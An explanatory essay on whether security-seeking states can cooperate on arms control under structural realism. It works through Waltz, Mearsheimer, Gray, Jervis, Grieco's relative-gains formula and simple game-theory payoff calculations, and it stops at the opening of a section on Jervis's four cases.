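# Arms control under structural realism: can states that seek security cooperate?

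## Anarchy, security and arms control: the terms of the debate

Arms control is military cooperation between states that may fight each other. Structural realism, also called neorealism, is a theory of international politics that starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or protect them. Structural realists have tended to expect little from arms control because no court can make a great power keep a treaty, and a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats may lose a war as a result. Yet governments continue to sign treaties limiting weapons. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

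Theorists dispute whether states can agree to limit their arms when nobody can hold them to their promises. The question is most puzzling when every state wants only to be safe. Governments have faced it over battleships, nuclear missiles and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many structural realists argue that rivals balance each other's power with or without treaties, and that treaties add little. Other theorists, including some realists, argue that restraint is sometimes the safest policy for a self-interested state.

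### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Theorists of international politics use "anarchy" in a narrower sense than the everyday one of disorder. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, defined it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989) as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force". Inside a country the government holds that monopoly, so a citizen can call the police on a thief or sue a cheat. States have no such authority to turn to, so each must see to its own defence by building up its forces or finding allies, a condition theorists call self-help. Nuclear weapons changed how some states protect themselves, as Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), but they created no authority above states. Self-help therefore remains, and a state still cannot be sure that a friend will stay one.

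Self-help does harm when the steps that make one state safer make another less safe, a situation known as the security dilemma. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which worry only burglars. One of his examples is the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Between the wars Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but the fleet could still threaten Japan. A state in Japan's position arms in response, which, as Waltz notes, then looks to the first state like proof that it was right to worry.

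Charles Glaser argues in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003) that rational states that want only security would never race or fight if there were no security dilemma, and that doubt about motives is an essential part of that dilemma. Two peaceful governments that knew each other's motives would have nothing to fear. In practice, each sees mostly the other's forces, and a state preparing to defend itself can look just like one preparing to attack. Glaser wrote in GW Research in 2011 that this problem grows worse where attacking is easy.

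A government most needs to know what its rival wants. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would expand only to become safer. A greedy state wants to expand even when it is already secure. Older writing uses the terms "status quo" and "expansionist" states, but *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser 1992) drops them because they blur the motive. A state that does not want territory for its own sake may still start a war to protect itself. Jervis attributes Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to this motive, since Japan could not supply its industry from its own territory and no international authority could guarantee its supplies.

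Greed comes in degrees, and Glaser adds an awkward mixture that the simple division leaves out, the state that is greedy and insecure at once. Getting the diagnosis wrong is costly. Against a greedy state the standard advice, which Glaser summarised in *Fear Factor* (2024), is to deter it with military strength and visible resolve. Against a frightened state the same build-up feeds the security dilemma. (Talk of what a state "wants" treats a whole government as one rational mind. Glaser concedes that this is inaccurate, and defends it as a way to isolate the pressure that the international system puts on any government.)

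### A dispute that runs through realism

Structural realists hold that anarchy and the distribution of power explain the main patterns of state behaviour. Earlier realists, above all Hans Morgenthau, had traced the struggle for power partly to a human desire to dominate. Waltz dropped that assumption and supposed only that states want at least to survive. He argued that arms races and alliances follow from states' situation, whatever their ideologies or forms of government, and that war recurs for the same reason, even if every state seeks only its own safety. He did not claim to explain why any particular war broke out. He also argued that too little power invites attack, while too much drives other states to arm and to combine against the strongest, so sensible leaders try to have "an appropriate amount of it". Matching a rival's power through arms or alliances is called balancing, and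 states can do it without a treaty.

Structural realists disagree about how much power a state should seek. Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, a long review of John Mearsheimer's book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, shows that the two camps start from much the same assumptions. Both accept that the system is anarchic, that great powers can hurt one another, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that survival comes first and that states act rationally. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, concludes that a great power should seize every worthwhile chance to gain power, because nobody can say how much will be enough later on. Defensive realists, among whom Mearsheimer counts Waltz, think a state can stop much earlier, since past some point extra power adds little safety and provokes resistance. They emphasise the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is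 to attack successfully compared with defending. *The Best Defense*, The National Interest's review of the same book, presents their argument that all states could in principle be safe at once where this balance favours the defender. The camps also disagree, according to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, over whether a state can reveal peaceful motives by changing its military posture. Snyder traces the dispute between the camps to an assumption that Mearsheimer leaves unstated, that great powers place an extremely high value on security. On Mearsheimer's view, a state that limits its arms gives up chances a prudent state should take, whereas on the defensive realists' view the limit may be the prudent choice.

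### What counts as arms control

The modern idea of arms control took shape around Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960. Washington and Moscow were offering each other plans for complete disarmament, with steps arranged so that the other side was bound to object, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin proposed a more modest approach. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they applied the term to all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims at "reducing the likelihood of war, its scope and violence if it occurs", or at reducing the political and economic burden of preparing for it. Arms control is still usually judged by those three aims. They rest on the claim, which Krepon reproduces in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that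 the relationship with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Even bitter opponents can share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants.

The definition does not require fewer weapons. Henry Kissinger, writing in the same period, thought that both sides should try to build retaliatory forces that could survive a first strike, which might well mean building more. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, likewise leaves open whether the level of armament has to fall. Vaynman's list of what agreements can regulate includes the number and type of weapons, where forces may deploy, how they may use their arms, and precautions against accidental war and surprise attack. This covers hotlines, such as the direct link between their capitals that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban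 missile crisis. It also covers rules of conduct, such as the two governments' Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at close quarters. Neither agreement eliminated any weapons. Schelling and Halperin went further and included unilateral steps and tacit understandings.

They also wrote that the aims of arms control and military strategy "should be substantially the same". Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005, likewise argues that a government working with its enemy to prevent surprise attack is still pursuing a national military policy. A realist therefore cannot dismiss arms control in this sense as a rejection of power politics, and has to ask whether cooperation protects a state better than the alternatives do. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding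 collections of essays on arms control, proposed as a test that the hazards an agreement removes must outweigh the risks its control measures introduce.

The definition is so broad that Vaynman's count includes the Treaty of Versailles, in which the victors of the First World War imposed limits on German forces. Her 225 agreements therefore do not by themselves show that equals can restrain each other. She also considers arms control rather rare, given how much arms races cost.

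### Two games

Theorists often reduce the problem to two states that each choose between restraint and arming without knowing what the other will do. Whether they cooperate depends on how each state ranks the four possible outcomes. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's, and higher numbers are better.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms.

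| Prisoner's Dilemma | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Anyone who describes an arms race with this table assumes that a state most prefers to be armed while its rival is not. Trust does not help such a state, because certainty that the rival will keep its promise only makes cheating more attractive. Jervis remarks that the players in this game have both offensive and defensive reasons to cheat.

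The Stag Hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if every man stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others go hungry.

| Stag Hunt | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state now prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. A holds back if it expects B to do the same, because it prefers 4 to 3, but arms if it expects B to arm, because it prefers 2 to 0. Neither state seeks a lead over its rival and each arms only out of fear, but that fear is enough to leave both with a payoff of 2. Jervis points out that this can easily happen, since a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him.

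For a defensive realist, the Prisoner's Dilemma roughly describes greedy states and the Stag Hunt describes security seekers. On Mearsheimer's account, a state that cares only about survival still wants the lead as insurance, so the Prisoner's Dilemma describes it too. Governments have sometimes ranked the outcomes in much this way, though not always completely. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommends building a line to Seistan after covering what would follow if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but it leaves out the case in which neither built.

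### Four questions for any agreement

Theory cannot settle in advance which table fits a given pair of rivals, so the evidence has to come from cases. A study of cases would start with whether each side wanted safety, expansion or some of both, but governments themselves often cannot tell. In Vaynman's opening example, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing in a Miami hotel on September 10, 1987, over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty three months later. Motives can also change. A state that is content today may not be content in ten years because, as Jervis stresses, leaders cannot bind their successors.

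Cheating on an arms control agreement can be hard to detect because states can develop many weapons in secret. Verification, which means checking by intelligence or inspection whether a party keeps to an agreement, can put the inspected state's security at risk, since inspectors who come to count missiles may learn other things that would be useful in a war. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections to be against the effect on American security.

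Detecting a violation does little good unless the injured side can respond before the violation becomes decisive. The time it has to detect the violation and respond is its response window. Informed people can disagree sharply about how long that window is. When American officials and scientists debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was so wide that it could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

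The last problem is who gains more, which theorists call the problem of relative gains. It can trouble even a state with no aggressive aims, because a rival may turn today's better bargain into tomorrow's military advantage. Waltz observes that when two powers dominate, each readily treats the other's loss as its own gain. Equal terms do not remove the problem. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British troops closer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey only half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could seize their colonies and stop their trade, and they might well have had their own reasons to think a fixed ratio of battleships unfair.

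## The realist case for relying on the balance of power

Before 1914, Britain protected itself against the German fleet by building more battleships and drawing closer to France and Russia, neither of which required Germany's consent. Many structural realists think states can generally rely on measures of this kind. A state that fears a rival can decide for itself to match the rival's strength, without trusting the rival's promises or inspecting its dockyards. If states do this reliably, an arms control treaty adds little, and a government that counts on one may neglect the forces that protect it.

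### How balances form

Waltz made the argument most fully in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he compared states to firms in a market. Each firm tries to make money, but competition holds prices down, a result none of them wanted. Waltz thought balances of power form in a similar way wherever states under anarchy want to survive.

When one state becomes stronger than its neighbours, they have to consider what it could do to them, whatever it currently intends. Some build up their own forces and others look for allies. States that do neither risk defeat, and the rest learn from their fate and copy the methods that have worked. These efforts push power back towards an even distribution. This can happen even if no state values balance for its own sake and every state would prefer to dominate, because each would face resistance from the others.

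As evidence, Waltz cited the resistance to Charles V, the Habsburg ruler of Spain, and later to Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He expected the pattern to repeat after the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that even a restrained one worries weaker states because they cannot tell how it will behave later. He named China, Japan, the European Union (or a German-led coalition) and, further in the future, Russia as powers that might restore a balance. He would not say when, because his theory deals with the pressures on states, and other theories are needed to explain how governments respond.

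In this account, treaties are products of power. Waltz writes that they must stay close to "the underlying distribution of national capabilities" or risk failure. One of his examples is Bretton Woods, the monetary system that the United States and its allies set up at the end of the Second World War. The system strongly affected what other countries could do, but the United States abandoned its rules in 1971 when it decided that the system no longer served American interests. Waltz grants that states obey most international law most of the time, but adds that strong states break it when they choose to.

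This claim is about which treaties last and doesn't address whether they are worth having. Two equal powers that would otherwise spend heavily to stay equal could both save money by agreeing to stop. Their treaty would fit the distribution of power exactly and meet one of the three aims Schelling and Halperin set for arms control.

### Why Waltz thought ratios of nuclear weapons mattered little

Waltz's view of nuclear weapons gives a further reason to doubt that treaties matter much. Before 1945 a government comparing armies or fleets had reason to count carefully, because the larger force might win. Once both sides have second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an enemy's attack in sufficient numbers to hit back, an attacker faces the loss of its cities however many weapons it has. Waltz therefore holds that two countries reach nuclear parity when both have second-strike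 forces, and that parity "does not require quantitative or qualitative equality". *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critique in The National Interest, quotes his claim that if no state can be confident of disarming another by attacking first, "force comparisons are irrelevant".

Waltz thought a deterrent force was easy to build, because bombs are small enough to hide and move, and a state could deliver them by truck or boat if it had to. His example in 2000 was China. By his figures, it had five to seven missiles that could reach almost any target in the United States, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. These missiles were vulnerable because they used liquid fuel and stood at fixed sites. Waltz asked whether an American president would still attack them and risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego, when China might have a few more missiles than American intelligence had counted,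 or one or two might survive. He thought this doubt alone was enough to deter an attack. For this reason, *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (Waltz, 1990) could describe nuclear weapons as a source of security at reasonable cost.

If Waltz is right, the exact warhead ratios that negotiators spend years on hardly affect anyone's safety. A treaty that allows one side 1,000 warheads and the other 1,200 leaves both able to retaliate, as they were before. Deep cuts could affect safety, but in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Waltz rejects the hope that American reductions would lead others to give up their weapons or their efforts to get them. He argues that a weaker state cannot build a conventional defence against the United States, so nuclear weapons are its only means of deterring Washington. He adds that the United States showed no intention of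 going below a second-strike force.

The argument leaves room for some arms control, perhaps more than Waltz's tone suggests. He considers the number of weapons unimportant only if neither side can disarm the other. An agreement would therefore have real value on his own terms if it ruled out something that threatened this condition, such as a better way of finding hidden missiles or of shooting down those that survived an attack. The condition also takes time to meet. Before the Soviet Union had much of a nuclear force, Francis Matthews, Harry Truman's navy secretary, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". American and Soviet leaders each later considered attacking China's young nuclear programme. They held back, but a state that is still building its deterrent cannot count on such restraint.

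Governments have also built far more weapons than Waltz thought they needed, as the superpowers did throughout the Cold War. Dodge writes in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) that China has since greatly increased its military spending and begun a major nuclear build-up. That is hard to explain if China's few vulnerable missiles already deterred the United States. Waltz could answer that he was describing what states need, and that governments often buy more. In that case, balancing without a treaty works but costs much more than he suggested.

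### Mearsheimer on institutions

In the early 1990s many Western leaders hoped that international institutions would keep the peace, as the balance of power had during the Cold War. While running for president in 1992, Bill Clinton said that the "cynical calculus of pure power politics" no longer made sense. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that this hope was unfounded. He defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and says that states negotiate these rules and must choose to obey them. An arms control treaty is an institution in this sense.

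His central claim is that such rules reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. The strongest states write them to keep or enlarge their share of power. He accepts that the NATO alliance helped to prevent a third world war. But he attributes Europe's stability to the balance between two superpowers, and sees NATO as the tool that one of them used to manage its side.

Two worries limit how far rivals can cooperate, even when both would gain. One is that the other side will cheat. Liberal institutionalists, who put more faith in institutions, have an answer to this, which Mearsheimer sets out fairly. They argue that rules can bring states together repeatedly, so that a state that cheats loses the benefit of future deals. Rules can also link issues, which gives the victim more ways to retaliate, and make violations easier to see and agreements easier to run. The victim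 answers cheating in kind, cooperation resumes when the cheat returns to the rules, and over many rounds a state gains more by complying than by cheating.

Mearsheimer replies that this reasoning suits trade better than weapons. A country whose partner breaks a tariff agreement loses some money and can raise its own tariffs the next year, but one whose rival secretly builds a decisive weapon may not survive long enough to respond. Liberal institutionalists, including Charles Lipson, have also said that this makes cooperation much harder in security. Mearsheimer adds that even if nobody could cheat, states would still worry about relative gains, meaning whether a rival benefits more from an agreement than they do.

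States can still cooperate under these conditions. Germany and the Soviet Union did so against Poland in 1939. Rivals can also make deals if the terms roughly match the distribution of power and settle the fear of cheating. Mearsheimer cites the superpowers' arms control agreements as examples, but he thinks such deals leave the underlying competition unchanged. Europe's great powers cooperated a good deal in the forty years before 1914 and still went to war.

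Mearsheimer says little about those agreements, which weakens his case. He accepts that an institution matters only if it produced cooperation that fear of cheating would otherwise have prevented. That is a fair test, but the institutionalist studies he examines closely concern oil and economic sanctions, so they bear on missiles only by analogy. The International Energy Agency, a group of mostly Western oil-importing countries, failed to coordinate its members in the oil crisis of 1979. During the Falklands War of 1982, the European Community helped Britain keep its partners' sanctions on Argentina in place, though he thinks Britain could have managed without it. He also says that a workable arms control deal must settle the fear of cheating. The distribution of power cannot do that by itself. Inspectors, exchanges of data and rules against hiding missiles at least partly settle that fear,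 and a treaty creates them. Glaser draws a more hopeful conclusion about cooperation from much the same premises.

### Colin Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist but not a structural realist, reached a harsher verdict in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). His first concern as a scholar was how to prevent nuclear war, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank. He argued that states can agree to limit their weapons only when they are on good terms, which is when the limits matter least. When they are close to war and most need limits, their hostility prevents agreement or wrecks it.

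On this view, rivals arm because their aims are incompatible, and when those aims change, the arms race slows and treaties follow. An observer who sees treaties and good relations together may then credit the treaties with an improvement that came before them. Dodge extends the argument to unilateral restraint. After the Cold War, the United States cut its forces, let most of its nuclear modernisation lapse and stopped testing warheads, but in her account none of its adversaries reciprocated. Her evidence counts against the belief that one state's restraint is enough to make its adversaries follow. It is weaker evidence against treaties, which exist so that neither side has to rely on the other following its example.

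Gray disagrees with Waltz and Mearsheimer about what makes arms control difficult. He blames political hostility, so he would expect arms control to become easy and pointless if that hostility ended. Mearsheimer would expect states to keep some fear of each other even then.

Gray's paradox does not easily explain agreements between states that were still enemies. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline with decades of rivalry still ahead of them, and the Cuban missile crisis had made them more willing to agree because it had frightened both. A defender of Gray can correctly reply that a hotline limits no weapons and required neither side to give up anything it valued. The paradox then applies only to limits on weapons that a state thinks it needs for its political aims. Whether it holds also depends on what "fail" means. Arms control could be said to fail whenever a rivalry continues,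 but Schelling and Halperin never promised that it would end one. If it fails only when it leaves war as likely as before, Gray's pattern of timing cannot show whether it fails, since a modest agreement between enemies might still remove one way for a war to start.

### The arithmetic of relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the worry about relative gains into a formula in the late 1980s. Let V be what a state gains from an agreement, W what its partner gains, and k how much the state minds a gap between them. The value of the agreement to the state is then

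U = V − k(W − V)

Let k be the amount a state subtracts from its own gain for every unit by which its partner gains more. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. The gap is 2, so A values the deal at 3 − 2k. At k = 1 that value is 1, and A signs. At k = 1.5 it is zero, and above that A refuses, even though the deal would leave it better off than no deal. B has no such reason to refuse, because the gap is in its favor.

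B could rescue the agreement by giving the other state 1 of its 5, which would leave both with 4. Concern about relative gains is therefore more likely to rule out particular terms than to rule out agreement altogether. But states can seldom divide military advantages as neatly as money, and they may not agree on what an equal division would be. Grey and the German government could not have settled their differences by reallocating one battleship, because each thought the same ratio favoured the other side.

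The formula's result depends on k. Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal, two political scientists who replied to Grieco in 1991, asked what makes it large or small. Powell's answer, as Mearsheimer reports it, is that gaps in gains matter when force is a usable option. If weapons let a state attack without heavy losses, a partner may use its extra gain to invade. But if war would badly damage whoever started it, a small advantage is of little use to the partner, and states can focus on their own gains. Snidal argues that k depends on the number of states. With only two, any gain one makes on the other shifts the whole balance. In a system of many roughly equal states, one that falls slightly behind can find partners, and its possible enemies are less likely to unite against it. Snidal concedes that relative gains still matter between two states, or where a few are much larger than the rest.

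Mearsheimer thinks the conditions Powell and Snidal describe are rare. It is hard to tell which weapons favour attack and which favour defence, and Powell gives no historical examples. Snidal needs many states of similar size, but past systems with several great powers usually had only five or six, often of very unequal strength. Mearsheimer also objects that Snidal's model assumes states share the gains from cooperation equally, which removes the problem it is meant to examine. He adds that both men rely on ideas realists already used, the offence–defence balance and the distribution of power. That last point is a good one, but it also counts against him, because if realist ideas explain when k is low, a realist has no reason to assume that k is always high.

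Economic evidence does not settle how much military rivals care about relative gains. Mearsheimer cites three studies of dealings among rich, mostly allied countries, in which governments worried more about who gained than about cheating. In one, Michael Mastanduno examined American policy towards Japan over a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Nobody in Washington expected a war with Japan, and Mearsheimer himself agrees with Powell that fear for survival cannot explain such concerns. The studies show that governments dislike falling behind commercially, but we can infer little from that about a missile treaty.

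The size of k can determine which of the two games from the previous section a pair of frightened states is playing. In the Stag Hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint, worth 4, to arming alone, worth 3. Suppose each state's sensitivity to a gap in payoffs is k = 0.5. Applying Grieco's formula to the original payoffs gives this table.

| Stag Hunt with k = 0.5 | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
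| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | −1.5, 4.5 |
| **A arms** | 4.5, −1.5 | 2, 2 |

Arming alone is now worth more than mutual restraint, and each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. The Stag Hunt has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither state wants to expand. With these payoffs, the change happens once k exceeds one third. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Mearsheimer can assume that states want to survive and conclude that they will seek a lead over each other.

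They also expose a tension between his argument and Waltz's. Waltz thinks a lead is worth almost nothing where both sides have secure second-strike forces, so k should be close to zero and an unequal treaty should do no harm. It is hard for a realist to argue both that ratios do not matter and that gaps in gains will prevent agreement when the same weapons are involved. Mearsheimer accepts that nuclear weapons are defensive when each side can destroy the other, but notes that the superpowers still competed intensely and cared a great deal about relative gains. This correctly describes how they behaved, but it leaves open whether they were right to worry. If they were not, a treaty that eased the worry could have spared both of them the expense of competing.

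### Do balances form, and in time?

The case for doing without treaties also depends on balances forming, but for years after 1991 no coalition formed against the United States. Glaser sets out two realist explanations. One, from William Wohlforth, is that the other powers saw no chance of success. The American lead was exceptionally large, economically and technologically as well as militarily. A coalition would have wasted some of its strength on coordination, so it would have needed more resources than the United States had. Any state that armed itself to join one would also have alarmed its neighbours long before it alarmed the United States, which was across an ocean.

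If Wohlforth is right, balancing is weakest when one state is furthest ahead, which is when the others would most want it. Critics of the balance of power can therefore raise an objection much like Gray's to arms control, that balancing works best between states that are already fairly evenly matched.

History before modern Europe gives more reason to doubt that power tends to balance. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examines eight cases from premodern and non-European state systems, covering more than two thousand years, and finds no general tendency towards balance. Rome conquered its rivals around the Mediterranean, and the kingdom of Qin had conquered the other Chinese states by 221 BC. Threatened states often waited for others to resist, and a conqueror that could govern what it took grew stronger with each victory. The European record on which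 Waltz relies may therefore show only one pattern among several.

The realist Randall Schweller attributes states' failures to balance to their domestic politics. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), he argues that a government may respond weakly to a dangerous rival because its leaders disagree about the threat, or because they fear that rearming would weaken their position at home. Waltz cites the case of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who said that his party would have lost the next election if he had called in 1935 for rearmament against Germany.

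Waltz answers such cases by saying that the structure of the system will "shape and shove" states without determining what they do. A government may ignore the pressure for a while and suffer for it later. He also allows that a dominant power can suppress balancing among the states it protects, as he thought the United States had done in Western Europe. A follower of his could add that conquest is less likely to succeed now than in the time of Rome and Qin, because a weak state with a few survivable nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer. China's build-up also fits his forecast, but Japan does not. Waltz expected Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons to fade with the memory of the Second World War, and in 2025 Japan still had none.

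These answers make the theory harder to refute but less useful to a government that has to choose a policy. They predict that a balance will return without saying when, and a country facing a rival needs to know whether others will respond in five years or in fifty. The same uncertainty applies to the rivalry in AI. Restoring a balance can also involve war. Coalitions stopped Napoleon's and Germany's bids for dominance, but they did so by fighting some of the largest wars in history. A treaty that prevented one such war would be very valuable, even if the balance would have returned without it.

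Glaser's other explanation for the lack of balancing after 1991 is that European governments and Japan were confident the United States did not want to attack or dominate them. He argues that if they had thought otherwise, a more united Europe had the resources to become a second superpower. China was less trusting and had no good partner, so it built up its own forces at a moderate pace. Some realists object that judgements about motives have no place in a structural theory, but Glaser replies that the security dilemma already depends on them. His explanation fits the behaviour of America's allies better than Wohlforth's does, but a realist who accepts it must also concede that if states can judge one another's motives well enough to leave a superpower unbalanced, they may sometimes be able to judge them well enough to limit their arms.

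## The case that self-interested rivals can cooperate

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals usually have something to negotiate about, because in few conflicts is one side's gain always the other's loss. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar might be glad to leave quietly, and the householder glad to let him go, but each may shoot first because he fears the other is about to fire. They have opposing interests in the householder's property, but both want to survive. Schelling called such situations mixed-motive games. Washington and Moscow were in one when they quarrelled over Berlin, since neither wanted to blunder into a nuclear war.

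Rivals with shared interests have a reason to want an agreement, but they may still break it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that states sometimes achieve common goals nonetheless. The two games described earlier help explain when a selfish government would keep its word.

### When keeping an agreement pays

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that meets its rival only once does better by arming. Real rivals expect to face each other for years, so a state that is considering cheating must take its rival's response into account. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other cheating, then arms permanently. Let T be the payoff in each round for arming while the rival holds back, R the payoff for mutual restraint, and P the payoff for mutual arming. In the earlier table these were 5, 3 and 1. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives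 the next round relative to the present one. δ is low for leaders who are impatient or who doubt that the agreement will last.

A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which adds up to

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state whose cheating stays hidden for n rounds gets T in each of them and P in every round afterwards:

[T(1 − δ^n) + Pδ^n] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

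δ^n ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each round before its rival notices, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterwards. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is one half. If the rival detects the cheating after one round, δ has to be at least 0.5, which requires very little patience. If detection takes three rounds, δ has to be about 0.79, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep the agreement if it expected to be caught within six rounds, but would cheat if it expected detection to take seven. Inspectors who find violations sooner can therefore sustain an agreement without the governments becoming more honest or patient.

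The result holds only if the rounds have no known end. If both states knew which round was the last, each would arm in that round because it would have no later punishment to fear. They would then have nothing to lose by arming in the round before, and so on back to the first. The formula also does not predict that patient states will cooperate. If each state expects the other to arm in every round, both will do so, and neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

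Mearsheimer replies to liberal institutionalists that the victim of military cheating may not survive to retaliate, which challenges the value assigned to P. The derivation assumes that a cheater's payoff drops back to 1 as soon as it is caught. A state that used the rounds before detection to build a lasting lead might instead keep getting 2, in which case δ^n must be at least two thirds to sustain cooperation. If the lead is worth 3 or more in every later round, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheater never ends up worse off than if it had complied. Early detection is therefore useful only if the injured state can still take the lead away.

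*Great Power Cooperation and Nuclear Risk Management*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, offers some historical support. It examines Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the superpowers' understanding of 1964 to 1966 about nuclear sharing in NATO. Cooperation was more likely to develop and last when policymakers had long time horizons, cheating was hard to conceal and neither side thought relative gains mattered. These conditions correspond to a high δ, a small n and a low k in Grieco's formula. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions, but they are useful because their outcomes differed. Moscow rejected Open Skies and broke off the moratorium, while the understanding on NATO helped clear the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

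In the Stag Hunt, each state likes mutual restraint best, so cooperation requires confidence that the rival will hold back, not a threat of punishment. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. With the earlier payoffs, a state that holds back expects 4p, since it gets 4 if the rival does the same and nothing otherwise. A state that arms expects 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, or when p is at least two thirds. A government that thinks its rival only slightly more likely than not to hold back should therefore still arm.

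### Making restraint less dangerous

The two-thirds threshold depends on how badly a state suffers if it holds back alone. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, a 50 per cent chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. If it were worth −4, the state would need a chance of about 86 per cent. Jervis regards the harm of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

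States that can absorb a setback have time to wait. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate disturbances on the Continent because the sea protected it, and it could wait until an aggressor's plans were clear before acting to stop him. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in serious danger by then, so its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. On this account, Austria was a more difficult neighbour than Britain because it was more vulnerable, not because it was greedier.

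A state may therefore gain by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets put their missiles in hardened shelters, because a government that does not fear losing its weapons has less reason to fire them early. In return, the United States would have given up some of its ability to threaten the Soviet Union. Jervis thinks the best arrangement is for a state to lose little if the other cheats but a lot if cooperation collapses altogether.

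Governments can also change what a rival expects of them. Jervis borrows Schelling's idea of dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and can see whether the other has performed before taking the next. Inspection also relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, although it can endanger the state that admits the inspectors, a problem that Andrew Coe and Vaynman have modelled. Governments can sometimes reassure a rival with words too. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy that Moscow knew it could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first.

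Making conflict more damaging is a less reliable way to encourage cooperation. If mutual arming becomes the worst outcome for both states, worse even than holding back while the other arms, the game becomes Chicken. A state that expects its rival to arm should then hold back, so each tries to appear committed to arming. States can also use the benefits of cooperation as leverage. Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, which they valued too much to lose.

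All of this depends on leaders understanding how their rivals see them, and often they do not. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Someone who reasons this way will take a frightened rival's protests as an admission of aggressive intent. But being sensitive to a rival's fears is also risky. British leaders, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy. Jervis thinks that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but that because Germany was discontented, the policy helped to destroy Europe.

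### Jervis's four cases

Measures like these ease the security dilemma without removing its cause. Jervis therefore asks when one state's efforts to protect itself threaten another. The answer depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is whether it is easier to take the other side's territory or to hold one's own.

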